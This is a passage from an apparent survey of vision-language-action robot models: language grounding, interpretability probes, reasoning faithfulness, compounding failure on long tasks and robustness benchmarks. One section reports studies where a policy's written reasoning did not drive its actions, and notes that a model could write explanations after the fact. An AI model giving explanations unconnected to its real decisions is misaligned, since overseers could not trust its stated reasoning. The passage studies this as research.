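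Bender and Koller's argument applies to PaLM but not directly to VLAs. They allow that a system might learn meaning from form paired with other data, and VLAs train on images and movements as well as text. RT-2 moved a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, which is the kind of evidence Harnad's account requires, because the robot matched the name to the right face.

Cameras and motors don't settle whether a robot understands, though. No behaviour could settle it for Searle, who assumes that the room's answers are perfect. For Harnad, a camera makes it possible to connect a word to an object, but training has to establish the connection. Imitation learning trains a robot to use any feature that helps predict the demonstrator's next movement. If the soup is always on the left, its position predicts the movement as well as its appearance does. Researchers can find out which of the two the robot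 has learned by changing only the soup's position or only its appearance.

### Changing the words, the object or the place

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes such changes to LIBERO, the benchmark on which most VLAs report scores above 90%. One LIBERO task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty spot where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm made almost the same movement as it had with the original instruction.

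These are single examples, but the success rates are consistent with them. Three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5) almost always failed when the objects were moved or the task changed slightly, even if the new task was made of familiar parts. The best result that Zhou and colleagues highlight after a change of position was π0.5's 38% success rate on the group of tasks in which only the goal varies. Policies could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove, but failed when told to do one and then the other. LIBERO-Plus, which introduces another altered version of the benchmark, also found that models tend to ignore the instruction.

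Much of this follows from how LIBERO is built. In the salad-dressing group, each of the ten tasks has its own scene, so a policy can tell from the picture which task it is in. In the group where only the goal varies, all ten tasks share one scene, and the picture can't reveal the goal. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave several VLAs a blank instruction in both groups:

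| Model | Own scene per task: correct → blank instruction | Shared scene: correct → blank instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |

Without instructions, these models succeeded roughly 10% of the time on the ten shared-scene tasks, about as often as a policy that picked one of the tasks at random. So VLAs do use language when the demonstrations made it necessary. How much they rely on it also varies by model. SmolVLA, a small VLA, dropped from 89% to 0% success without an instruction, even where each task had its own scene.

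Older policies also relied on the scene. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) tested four designs on simulated tasks whose instructions mix words with pictures, as in "put the [picture of a letter] on the [picture of a tray]". At the easiest level, the designs succeeded on 63% to 79% of tasks. When the researchers kept the pictures but replaced the words with random characters or unrelated words, success was still 44% to 57%. When they kept the words but removed the pictures, it was 60% to 67%, although "put the … on the …" names no object. These models are much smaller than current ones, so their scores are weak evidence about robots in 2026. The method is still useful because the researchers decided in advance which changes a robot should tolerate and which should make it fail.

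Many tests of language check only the first kind of change. They reword the instruction without changing its meaning and count continued success as a sign of understanding. But a policy that ignores the words entirely gets a perfect score on this test, as does one that reacts only to the word "soup". Zhou and colleagues interpret their models' stability under rewording as overfitting, although their introduction describes the same models as very sensitive to paraphrase.

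Testing a robot with a paraphrase is informative only if researchers also test a change of meaning in the same scene. "Grab the soup" should produce the same movement as "pick up the soup", and "pick up the butter" should move the arm to the butter. Researchers also have to score the butter instruction by whether the robot picks up the butter. If they check only for the soup, they count a robot that obeys the new instruction as a failure, just like one that freezes.

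A large reaction to a changed word doesn't prove that a robot understands the word. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, edited the instructions for 10,000 moments from LIBERO recordings and measured the effect on the movements that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 generated. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had one of the largest effects. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. For GR00T, it had about the same effect as replacing a noun with a synonym, although a synonym should change nothing and an absent object should make the task impossible. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every movement with the original demonstration, so their results show that the word "right" changed the output, but not whether the arm would have moved right.

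Grant and colleagues tested the simplest change of meaning by telling π0.5 not to do a task. It did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. The test is harsh because no demonstrator had shown the policy how to refrain, and 30 attempts is a small sample. Still, the policy clearly failed to respond to the word "not", which would be dangerous in a kitchen.

### A word that picks out a place

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes a test that separates grasping from choosing what to grasp. Five household objects lie on a simulated table, and the instruction is always "grasp the" plus the name of one object. The required motion is the same every time, so only the object's name determines the target. The researchers count how often the robot ends up holding the right object, how often it grasps anything, and how often its hand finishes within 5 centimetres of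 the right object.

In the most revealing version, the table has five regions. During training, each object appears in three of them, and at test time it appears in one of the other two. The policy, SmolVLA, has therefore handled every object and reached into every region, but never in the combinations used in the test.

| Measure | Familiar pairings | New pairings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the right object | 44% | 0% |
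| Grasps any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ends near the right object | 100% | 2% |

The word in the instruction most likely still guided the arm, but to the regions where the object used to be. The policy ended near the right object one time in fifty. If it had ignored the word and reached into a random region, it would have done so about one time in five. This explanation is more specific than the conclusion of Emukpere and colleagues that the policy kept much of its ability to grasp but lost the ability to follow the instruction.

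In Harnad's terms, the name became connected to something the robot could pick out, but the robot had learned the wrong feature. During training, an object's location predicted the right movement just as well as its appearance did. A person watching the robot in its usual setting could not have told which feature it was using, because the hand reached the right object every time.

Varying the positions more widely did not solve the problem. When objects could lie anywhere on the table, SmolVLA held the right one in only 2% of attempts, even after 100,000 demonstrations. It grasped any object in only 12%, compared with 98% when objects stayed close to their usual places, so the motor skill was not very robust either. π0.5, which is about eight times larger, did slightly better, holding the right object in 6% of attempts and any object in 15%. The experiment tested only two policies in one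 simulator. Both learned the objects' positions, but other VLAs may learn appearance instead. The results do show that a familiar scene is a poor test of understanding.

### Reaching the right object and failing to grasp it

Some robots have the opposite problem. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, indirect wording and clutter. The researchers measured what they call "intention", meaning whether the gripper came close to the correct object at any point. They also recorded whether it grasped the object and whether the robot completed the task.

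A version of π0 fine-tuned on the benchmark's robot data averaged 84.5% for intention, 54.4% for grasping and 30.4% for the whole task. With an unfamiliar target, such as a keyboard to put the carrot on, intention was 100% and success was 24.4%. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the vision-language model inside a VLA gives the robot a good idea of what to do, but that the robot fails in carrying it out.

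When the researchers changed only where the object should go, the rate of successful grasps sometimes changed by up to 40 percentage points, although picking up a carrot should be the same task whether it ends up on a plate or on a wheel. The robots also grasped a coke can, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, more reliably than a carrot, which appeared often. The difficulty depended more on the object's shape than on whether the robot had encountered it before.

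However, the "intention" score can overstate how well a policy understands an instruction. In the simplest scenes, the table holds only the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy could get a high score by approaching whatever looks graspable. When the instruction ruled out an irrelevant object with a word like "not", π0's intention score dropped from 95.9% to 71.9% and its success rate from 46.5% to 22.2%. When the wording was indirect and the table also held a tempting distractor, its intention score fell to 38.9%. In one such case, the robot had to find "rabbit's favorite vegetables" with a toy rabbit on the table. The robot tried to move the wrong objects in these harder cases, so the problem was no longer only in physically carrying out the task.

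The vision-language model may have understood instructions better before it was trained to move a robot. Fang and colleagues asked PaliGemma, the model π0 is built on, simple questions about the same instructions and objects, and it handled them considerably better than the robot did. They suspect that training on movements damages the language ability the VLA was supposed to inherit. Extra training on reworded instructions restored the intention score for unusual verbs but not the success rate.

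Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found a similar gap in a version of π0 that writes a plan before it moves. On familiar tasks the written plan was always right, and most failures came from movements that didn't carry it out. For example, the arm might take the cream cheese when the plan was to pick up the soup. To fix this, they generated several possible movements, ran each in a simulator, and had a vision-language model choose the one whose outcome matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks, and the method beat earlier ones by up to 15% on new combinations of known tasks. The method adds an ability to predict outcomes, which the policy didn't reliably use by itself, and it needs a simulator good enough to supply the predictions.

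### What researchers find inside the network

Behavioural tests can't distinguish a policy that represents the sponge from a very large lookup table unless they include a case the table doesn't cover. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the networks directly.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained probes on the internal activity of all 33 layers of OpenVLA while it moved bowls in LIBERO. The probes predicted whether statements such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the gripper has grasped the bowl" were true at each moment, with more than 90% accuracy in most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such order. They connected the probes to a separate reasoning program, which could then track the task as the robot worked.

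The 90% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Lu and colleagues kept every statement that was true between 1% and 99% of the time and didn't balance the data, so a probe that always output "false" would be 95% accurate on a statement that is true 5% of the time. The ten tasks also share almost the same layout, and all the recordings came from successful runs. A probe could therefore predict most of the remaining statements using only which task was under way and how far along it was.

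Probes also can't show whether a network uses the information they detect. Grant and colleagues could read the type of instruction, such as correct, blank or negated, from the late layers of each VLA they tested with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 carried out the task even when told not to, though it must have encoded some trace of the "do not".

To find out what drives the movement, researchers have to change the internal activity and see what the robot does. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) did this for concepts such as "slow". Most of the units examined inside the VLA still represented recognisable concepts from its earlier language training, and strengthening those related to "slow" made the robot move more slowly. This is better evidence of understanding than a probe can give, because it shows that the internal state affects the action as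 well as representing something. The evidence covers simple qualities of movement, which are very different from facts about objects, such as "the pan is hot".

Grant and colleagues went further and replaced a policy's activity entirely. They recorded the activity of π0.5 during one task, then inserted it into the network while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. Across 1,968 simulated runs, the arm followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they inserted activity from a block-stacking task when the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they inserted activity from the soft-toy task during the block-stacking instruction, the arm switched tasks in 18 of 26 runs.

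They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or whatever block was in the way. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed coordinates and has no concept of the object.

This conclusion is too strong as a description of the whole network. The researchers inserted the activity into the last two of the 18 layers that generate π0.5's actions. In almost any system that works, one would expect layers so close to the output to contain something like motor commands for a particular place. The robot also went to the new position when nobody altered the network's activity, so some earlier part of the network had used the camera image to locate the object. And in four of the five VLAs, editing the activity of the vision-language part was enough to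 make the robot pursue the right goal without an instruction. So an internal state represents the goal and influences what the robot does. These experiments don't show whether that state represents "the soup in the basket" or "the movement that goes with this scene".

### Whether written reasoning causes the movement

Some VLAs write a few sentences before each movement, such as "the gripper is above the pot, so grasp the pot". If the text guides the movement, people can read it to see what the robot is about to do and correct it in time. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if writing it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. The direct test of faithfulness is to overwrite the text. If someone changes "keep to the lane" to "turn right", a driving policy with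 faithful reasoning turns right.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran this kind of test on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated arm. They let it complete 100 attempts with its own reasoning, then repeated the same attempts with other text in its place:

| Text given to the policy | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
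| Its own reasoning with actions reversed ("grasp" becomes "release") | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In a larger test of 1,509 attempts, Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer the reasoning towards true statements. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, as judged by another AI model. The task success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

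The text had some effect, since the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. But the effect had little to do with the text's meaning. When the reasoning included a plan to grasp or release something, the fingers' movement matched the plan in 9% of cases and was the opposite in 15%. In the rest, the fingers hardly moved, which may be reasonable if the hand still had to move into position, but the opposite movements are harder to justify.

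Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same policy and found a large effect. They used the ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so the picture doesn't reveal the goal. With the correct instruction, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 97.3% of the time. They then swapped the object names in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The policy wrote its reasoning from the faulty instruction and completed the original task in 11.5% of attempts. Finally, they kept the faulty instruction but inserted the reasoning the policy would have written from the correct one. Success rose to 59.3%, improving on all ten tasks.

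The researchers also tested the reverse, keeping the instruction correct but swapping the objects in the reasoning, and success fell from 97.3% to 76.5%. In one failure they inspected, the robot picked up the cream cheese box named in the altered text.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact and used a mixture of tasks, in most of which the policy could infer the goal from the scene, so the reasoning added no information it couldn't get elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues removed the goal from every other source, so the policy had to take it from the reasoning. When they corrupted the reasoning on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, success fell by about 19 percentage points where the tasks shared a scene and the goal varied, and by 3 to 6 points in the other groups. The average drop was about 8 points, and Karnik and colleagues estimate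 that their 100-attempt test could have missed an effect of up to about 10.

So the text can cause the movement, but mainly by naming the object, much as a second instruction would. Neither study shows that the policy follows the steps it writes. Before the decisive test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The remaining gap was 38 points, perhaps partly because the policy's input contained two contradictory texts.

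Karnik and colleagues got better results when they applied the same steering method to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a short justification and then plans a path for a car. In one scene, the car was turning left on a yellow arrow, but the model's reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning that mentioned the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. Across 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. It's unclear why Alpamayo responds to steering and DeepThinkVLA mostly doesn't. The two models differ in size, training and task, and slowing down is a much simpler response than closing a gripper at the right moment.

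Even in driving, a model's movements can improve without its reasoning improving. Foutter and colleagues tested an Alpamayo model on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded good driving. After training, it often planned more accurate paths even where a human judge found its reasoning the same or worse. The researchers then trained a policy to keep its description of the scene, its justification and its movement consistent with one another. It responded 1.6 times as well as a leading policy to rare situations that they edited into the images. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it, because a policy could choose its path first and write a matching explanation afterwards.

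## How success falls as tasks get longer

A robot that needs ten steps to clear a table has ten chances to fail. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the earlier steps went, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. The first two steps both succeed with probability p × p, the first three with probability p × p × p, and all n of them with probability

P(task succeeds) = pⁿ

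A robot that gets 95% of its steps right therefore completes a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps, one retry each | 20 steps, one retry each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

If a robot succeeds at each step 95% of the time, its chance of finishing a task drops to half after about 14 steps, compared with about 69 steps at 99%. So a robot that fails a fifth as often per step can manage tasks about five times as long with the same chance of finishing.

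The last two columns show success rates when the robot can retry each failed step once. If each attempt fails 5% of the time, both attempts at a step fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so a ten-step task succeeds about 97% of the time. This calculation assumes that the robot notices the failure, can undo it, and is as likely to succeed on the second attempt as on the first, regardless of what went wrong.

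*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a test on a real robot making pour-over coffee that gave evidence against the last assumption. When the robot failed at either of two steps with the filter, retrying with the same policy succeeded 14 times out of 100 at one step and 8 out of 100 at the other. The researchers then added a small network that uses the recent history to adjust the next movement, and the robot recovered 94 and 82 times out of 100, respectively.

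Most of the value of a retry comes from the robot doing something different on the second attempt. If a retry works 14% of the time, it raises a step's success rate from 95% to 95.7%, and ten such steps in a row succeed 64% of the time, which is hardly better than with no retry. The ten-step success rate rises to 97% if the retry works 94% of the time.

### Testing the formula

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, compared the formula with a robot's results in simulated kitchens. The robot's VLA succeeded on 80% of single-step tasks. They had a language model choose the steps and tested the system on 20 tasks of 2 to 15 steps, all of which required driving between parts of the kitchen. The last column shows results for a later version with several fixes, discussed below.

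| Steps in the task | Predicted from 80% per step | Original system | With fixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 (13 tasks) | 50% | 23% | 54% |
| 5–15 (7 tasks) | 25% | 11% | 34% |
| All | 41% | 19% | 47% |

The original system's predicted and observed success rates both halve between the shorter and the longer tasks, so the formula gets the proportional drop about right. This could be luck, because the 11% represents only four successes. But at both lengths, the observed rate was less than half the predicted rate. For the formula to give 19%, the success rate per step would have to be about 64% instead of 80%.

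The planner could also repeat a failed step, which should have raised the robot's success rate above the prediction. Something about doing the steps in sequence made them harder.

### Why steps are harder in a sequence

One reason success falls on longer tasks is state drift, in which each small error takes the scene further from the demonstrations and makes the next error more likely. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) found this in trials of four policies on a two-armed robot, especially when something blocked the camera's view or a pull went off course.

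In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad drift can get. Suppose a policy makes the wrong decision 1% of the time in familiar situations. If it always returned to a familiar situation after an error, it would average one error in 100 decisions. If it got every decision wrong after its first error, it would average 37 errors in those 100 decisions. They proved that in the worst case the total penalty for errors grows with the square of the task's length.

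Real policies are far from this worst case. *Foresight* (2026) reports that the policy that won a 2025 household robotics contest needed an average of 427 rounds of looking and moving to complete four of the contest's tasks. If 1% of rounds had contained a fatal error, it would have finished about 1% of the time. To finish half the time, it would need to avoid fatal errors in 99.84% of rounds. A policy that completes such tasks must be correcting most of its small errors, which it can do because it gets a new camera image each round.

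A step can also succeed but make the next one fail, as with the badly grasped hook in the Text2Motion example. In the kitchen tests, the robot often drove to the right counter but stopped where its arm couldn't do the job. An 80% success rate on separate tasks reflects little of this problem, because each task starts with the robot in a reasonable position.

Failures also share causes, such as a glossy worktop that causes depth-camera errors. For a given average success rate per step, shared causes increase the share of long tasks completed but make retries less useful. If a robot never fails in half of all kitchens and fails 10% of steps in the other half, it averages 95% per step. It completes 67% of ten-step tasks, compared with 60% if the failures were spread evenly across kitchens. One retry per step raises this to 95%, compared with 97.5% if they were spread evenly. If the same cause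 also defeats the retry, as seems to have happened with the coffee filter, the retry adds almost nothing.

Retrying can't fix some mistakes. For example, a robot can't try again to pick up an object that has ended up behind the fridge, out of its reach. After Wang and colleagues made their improvements, many of the remaining failures involved dropped objects or collisions that had disturbed the scene.

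Finally, the system can lose track of what it has done. A closed fridge looks the same before and after the food goes in. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its policy images from the previous two seconds and an estimate of how far along the task is. Replacing a simple clock with this estimate raised the share of household tasks completed only from 25.2% to 26.9%.

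The 2025 contest winner often stopped before reaching the goal, as SayCan had, but for a different reason. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, its developers, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), traced many of its failures to demonstration recordings that continued after the task was complete, because the policy learned from those frames too. For the 2026 contest, they cut the recordings at the moment of success.

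### Checking the result of each step

SayCan's planner received almost no feedback between skills. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), also from Google, added feedback as text. After each skill, a detector reported whether it had succeeded, and other models or people could describe the scene or answer the planner's questions. The language model used this information to choose the next step, so it could repeat a failed grasp or change the plan. The feedback helped most when the researchers deliberately interfered with the robot, because a planner that treats every skill as successful cannot respond when one fails.

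This makes it more likely that the robot notices a failure, but doesn't make the next attempt any better. The fixes that Wang and colleagues added address both problems, without changing the VLA:

| Added in turn | Success on the 20 kitchen tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Original system | 19% |
| Summary of a demonstration, with the order of steps | 25% |
| Searchable memory of earlier camera images | 29% |
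| Check that the target is within reach, and move the base if not | 40% |
| Correct the hand's position using the depth camera | 47% |

Checking where the robot was standing produced the largest gain, and was the only single addition whose effect was clearly more than chance. All the fixes together raised success from 18% to 49% in new kitchen layouts, and from 5 to 13 out of 20 attempts on a real robot. With the fixes, the system did slightly better than the formula predicts, as it should if retries help.

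Robots can also carry out long tasks without a separate planner. Xiaomi's VLA, which takes in the whole instruction, scored 44% to 45% when Wang and colleagues tested it on the same kitchen tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) attributes the model's abilities largely to more than 100,000 hours of recorded movement. The paper also reports that the model packed a suitcase by itself over more than ten minutes, although one video doesn't show how often it succeeds.

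Other attempts to supervise a policy with a higher-level system have had smaller effects. The team behind the coffee robot added a coordinating model that diagnoses failures and tells the policy how to correct them. In the team's own tests on 100 simulated household tasks, success rose from 40.6% to 45.4%, but the team selected these runs from several batches, so the exact gain is uncertain. For the contest's hidden test, the team had to use a much smaller coordinator because of memory limits. Success there was 32.05% with the coordinator and 30.95% for the team's separate entry without it. The small coordinator sometimes interrupted the robot when it was doing fine.

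Larchenko and colleagues had one OpenAI model watch the cameras and call in another, GPT-6 Astra, when the policy got stuck. They could not attribute any gain to the interventions. On one task the score rose from 0.17 to 0.67, but this came from two runs, and Astra did nothing in one of them. On two tasks that involve attaching parts, the score stayed at zero because Astra handed control back to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

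Letting Astra control the robot for the whole task worked much better. The agent first practised each task in training scenes and wrote notes for itself. On 14 tasks, it scored an average of 0.639 on a scale where 1 is complete success, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy. Larchenko and colleagues had chosen these tasks because the policy was weak on them and the agent either seemed better or could hardly do worse, so the comparison overstates the agent's general advantage. The agent also ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per attempt.

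In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), researchers gave Astra ten times the usual number of movements on RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could detect a failed action and try another approach. It still had trouble confirming that a step had worked, recovering from serious mistakes, and keeping track of many subtasks. In one kind of test, it would focus on the current step and leave the fridge open. On real robots, the researchers found that safety constraints, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time made it much harder to raise the success rate by allowing more attempts.

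### Household tasks that take several minutes

The most demanding regular test of long tasks is Stanford University's annual BEHAVIOR Challenge. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels must complete household activities such as putting away groceries or cooking a brisket. The 50 tasks in the first contest averaged 6.6 minutes and lasted up to 14, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). Each task came with 200 human demonstrations.

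The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goals that the robot achieves. The results below are from test scenes the teams hadn't seen.

| Contest and rank | Team | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, 1st | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, 2nd | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025, 4th | The North Star | 0.120 | 7.6% |
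| 2026, 1st | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, 2nd | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, 3rd | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The 2025 figures come from Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, and the 2026 figures from He and colleagues, who entered as IF1001. The 2026 contest added 50 tasks to the original 50 and cut the time limit from twice as long as a person takes to 1.5 times as long. The new tasks were a little easier for He and colleagues' system. On the original 50, in scenes open to all teams, it completed 38.1%, more than three times the 2025 winner's 11.2%, despite the shorter time limit.

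Even the 2026 winner completed fewer than half of its attempts. The Q-score gives partial credit, so it can be high even when a robot often fails to complete the task. If a task has ten goals and the robot achieves each one 95% of the time, independently, its average Q-score is 0.95 but it completes the task only 60% of the time. The coffee robot showed an extreme gap in its developers' own runs on the contest tasks, averaging 0.84 on storing food but completing the task only once in ten attempts.

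The results also varied widely between tasks. The robot succeeded every time on 11 tasks and never on 12 others. It made microwave popcorn ten times out of ten, cooked bacon twice, and achieved none of the goals in making pizza. Task length can't explain all of this variation, and the average success rate is a poor guide to any one task.

Many failures seem to depend on chance rather than a complete lack of ability. When He and colleagues took the best result for each scene from all their past evaluations, success rose from about 41% to 79.5%. The evaluations used different versions of the system, so this isn't the success rate that repeated attempts would give, but some version had managed the task at least once in most of the scenes. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid assembling an entry this way, and a robot in a real kitchen can't reset the room after a failed attempt.

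### Failures of planning and failures of movement

SayCan failed some long tasks because of bad plans and others because of bad movements, and researchers have since divided failures the same way on harder tests. Wang and colleagues examined the 81 failures of their original kitchen system and assigned each to the earliest error that the robot never corrected. Planning accounted for 21% of failures, navigation and positioning for 26%, and handling objects for 53%. An AI model generated the initial labels and people checked them. Three reviewers agreed on 26 of the 30 cases they labelled independently.

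With all the fixes in place, 53 attempts failed: one through planning, five through navigation or positioning, and 47 through handling. Of the 17 attempts that had previously failed through bad planning, nine now succeeded and six got far enough to fail at handling, so the rise in handling failures from 43 to 47 doesn't mean the robot became clumsier.

Larchenko and colleagues saw the same thing when they compared their 2025 and 2026 policies on ten household tasks. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing things in the wrong order fell from 13.0 to 6.7, and falls decreased from 7.2 to 4.5, but dexterity failures rose from 29.8 to 32.2. The counts aren't whole numbers because they divided each attempt that failed for several reasons among those reasons. Astra had a similar weakness in their tests, mostly in pouring, precise placement and efficient movement.

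Movement is therefore the larger problem on these benchmarks, but they probably understate how hard planning is, because the contest tasks are known in advance. Larchenko and colleagues' policy receives a learned code for which of the 100 tasks to do, rather than an instruction in words, and it has 200 examples of the right order of steps for each task. A robot in someone's home would have to work out the order for a request that nobody had demonstrated.

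A robot can also have the right plan and fail to follow it. In one task, their policy had to put a storage box in position and then fill it with books. It sometimes reached for the books first, even though its internal estimate of the current stage was correct.

Language models also fail more often on longer tasks when no robot is involved. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge it required, so the models only had to carry out a long series of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Small models that were perfect at a single step still failed sooner than large ones. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more errors when their input included their own earlier errors. Increasing model size alone didn't fix this, but having models reason before each answer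 largely did.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding formula to AI agents in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Instead of counting steps, he measured a task by how long it takes a person, and supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

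where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 80% of 19-minute tasks, but could be 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute.

Ord used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, mostly on software tasks. He found that the curve fitted well, and took this as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts, any of which can make the whole task fail. He said nobody knew whether the curve would fit other kinds of task.

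One objection is that a single rate ignores differences in difficulty. If some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, success falls quickly at first as the hard tasks fail, then slowly because the remaining ones are easy. METR's curve has roughly this shape. METR estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. A constant rate that matched the 59-minute result would put 80% success at 19 minutes. Sinha and colleagues' results raise the opposite objection, because a model thrown off by its own errors becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. The two effects could partly cancel out and make the rate look constant when it isn't.

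Neither account seems to have been tested directly on robots. The kitchen experiment comes closest to testing Ord's. The predicted decline with length was about right, but the predicted overall success rate was far too high. However, the experiment measured length in steps rather than minutes and had only two groups of tasks. The BEHAVIOR tasks have known durations, but they differ so much in content, as with making popcorn and making pizza, that a curve fitted to them would mix the effect of length with the effect of content.

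The first of the kitchen fixes comes closest to separating planning from execution. It gave the planner the correct order of steps, and success rose only from 19% to 25%, a difference that could be chance. To repeat Sinha and colleagues' experiment properly, researchers would have to give a robot the right plan and measure whether its tenth grasp is worse than its first. They would also have to restore the scene before each step, because a robot's earlier mistakes change the scene that later steps start from.

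## How success falls on tasks unlike the training examples

A robot can fail even a one-step task if something about it is new. Researchers have tested robots on familiar tasks seen from a different camera angle or begun from a different pose, tasks with a new object, new combinations of familiar parts, and tasks with entirely new objects and motions. A person would probably find each of these harder than the one before, but VLAs' success rates don't follow that order closely. Moving a camera sometimes lowers success more than introducing a new object does.

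### A changed view or starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed 40 standard LIBERO tasks one feature at a time: camera position, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image quality or object layout. It tested ten policies trained only on the original versions. The better ones succeeded about 95% of the time on the original tasks, but several fell below 30% when the camera position or starting pose changed.

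In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a newer VLA, ABot-M0, on the same 10,030 variants, again without extra training on them. The table compares it with three of the 2025 policies.

| Change | π0 | UniVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Lighting | 85% | 69% | 89% | 95% |
| Background | 81% | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Image noise and blur | 79% | 21% | 76% | 90% |
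| Wording | 59% | 70% | 80% | 84% |
| Object layout | 69% | 32% | 74% | 79% |
| Camera view | 14% | 2% | 56% | 66% |
| Starting pose | 6% | 46% | 32% | 61% |
| All variants | 54% | 43% | 70% | 80% |

ABot-M0 succeeded 80% of the time, ten percentage points more than the best of the 2025 policies, but it failed almost 40% of the time when the arm started in a different pose. Ma and colleagues ran each variant only once, so their results don't show whether the robot would succeed twice in a row.

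Fei and colleagues call their changes modest, which is fair for some of them. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees in some variants, but in others they doubled its distance from the scene or moved it around the scene by up to 75 degrees. They also removed many variants that most of their baseline models could solve, which makes the benchmark somewhat harder than a random sample of such changes. OpenVLA-OFT scored 37% with changed starting poses in their first analysis and 32% in the finished benchmark.

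A second camera explains some of the differences between policies. OpenVLA-OFT has one on the robot's wrist, and its view barely changes when someone moves the main camera. After a change of view, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time with the wrist camera and 17% without it. Three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded on 43% to 67% of attempts when the main camera's image was completely black. A policy that scores well in poor light may therefore only be relying on its wrist camera.

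In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems, including false readings of the hand's position and delays before a command reaches the motors. They applied 22 changes at three strengths to 40 tasks and ran each combination five times. With the unaltered runs, this came to 93,800 runs across seven policies. The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of unaltered runs and 40% to 63% of altered ones. Hiding part of the image lowered success the most, and adding irrelevant objects lowered it the least.

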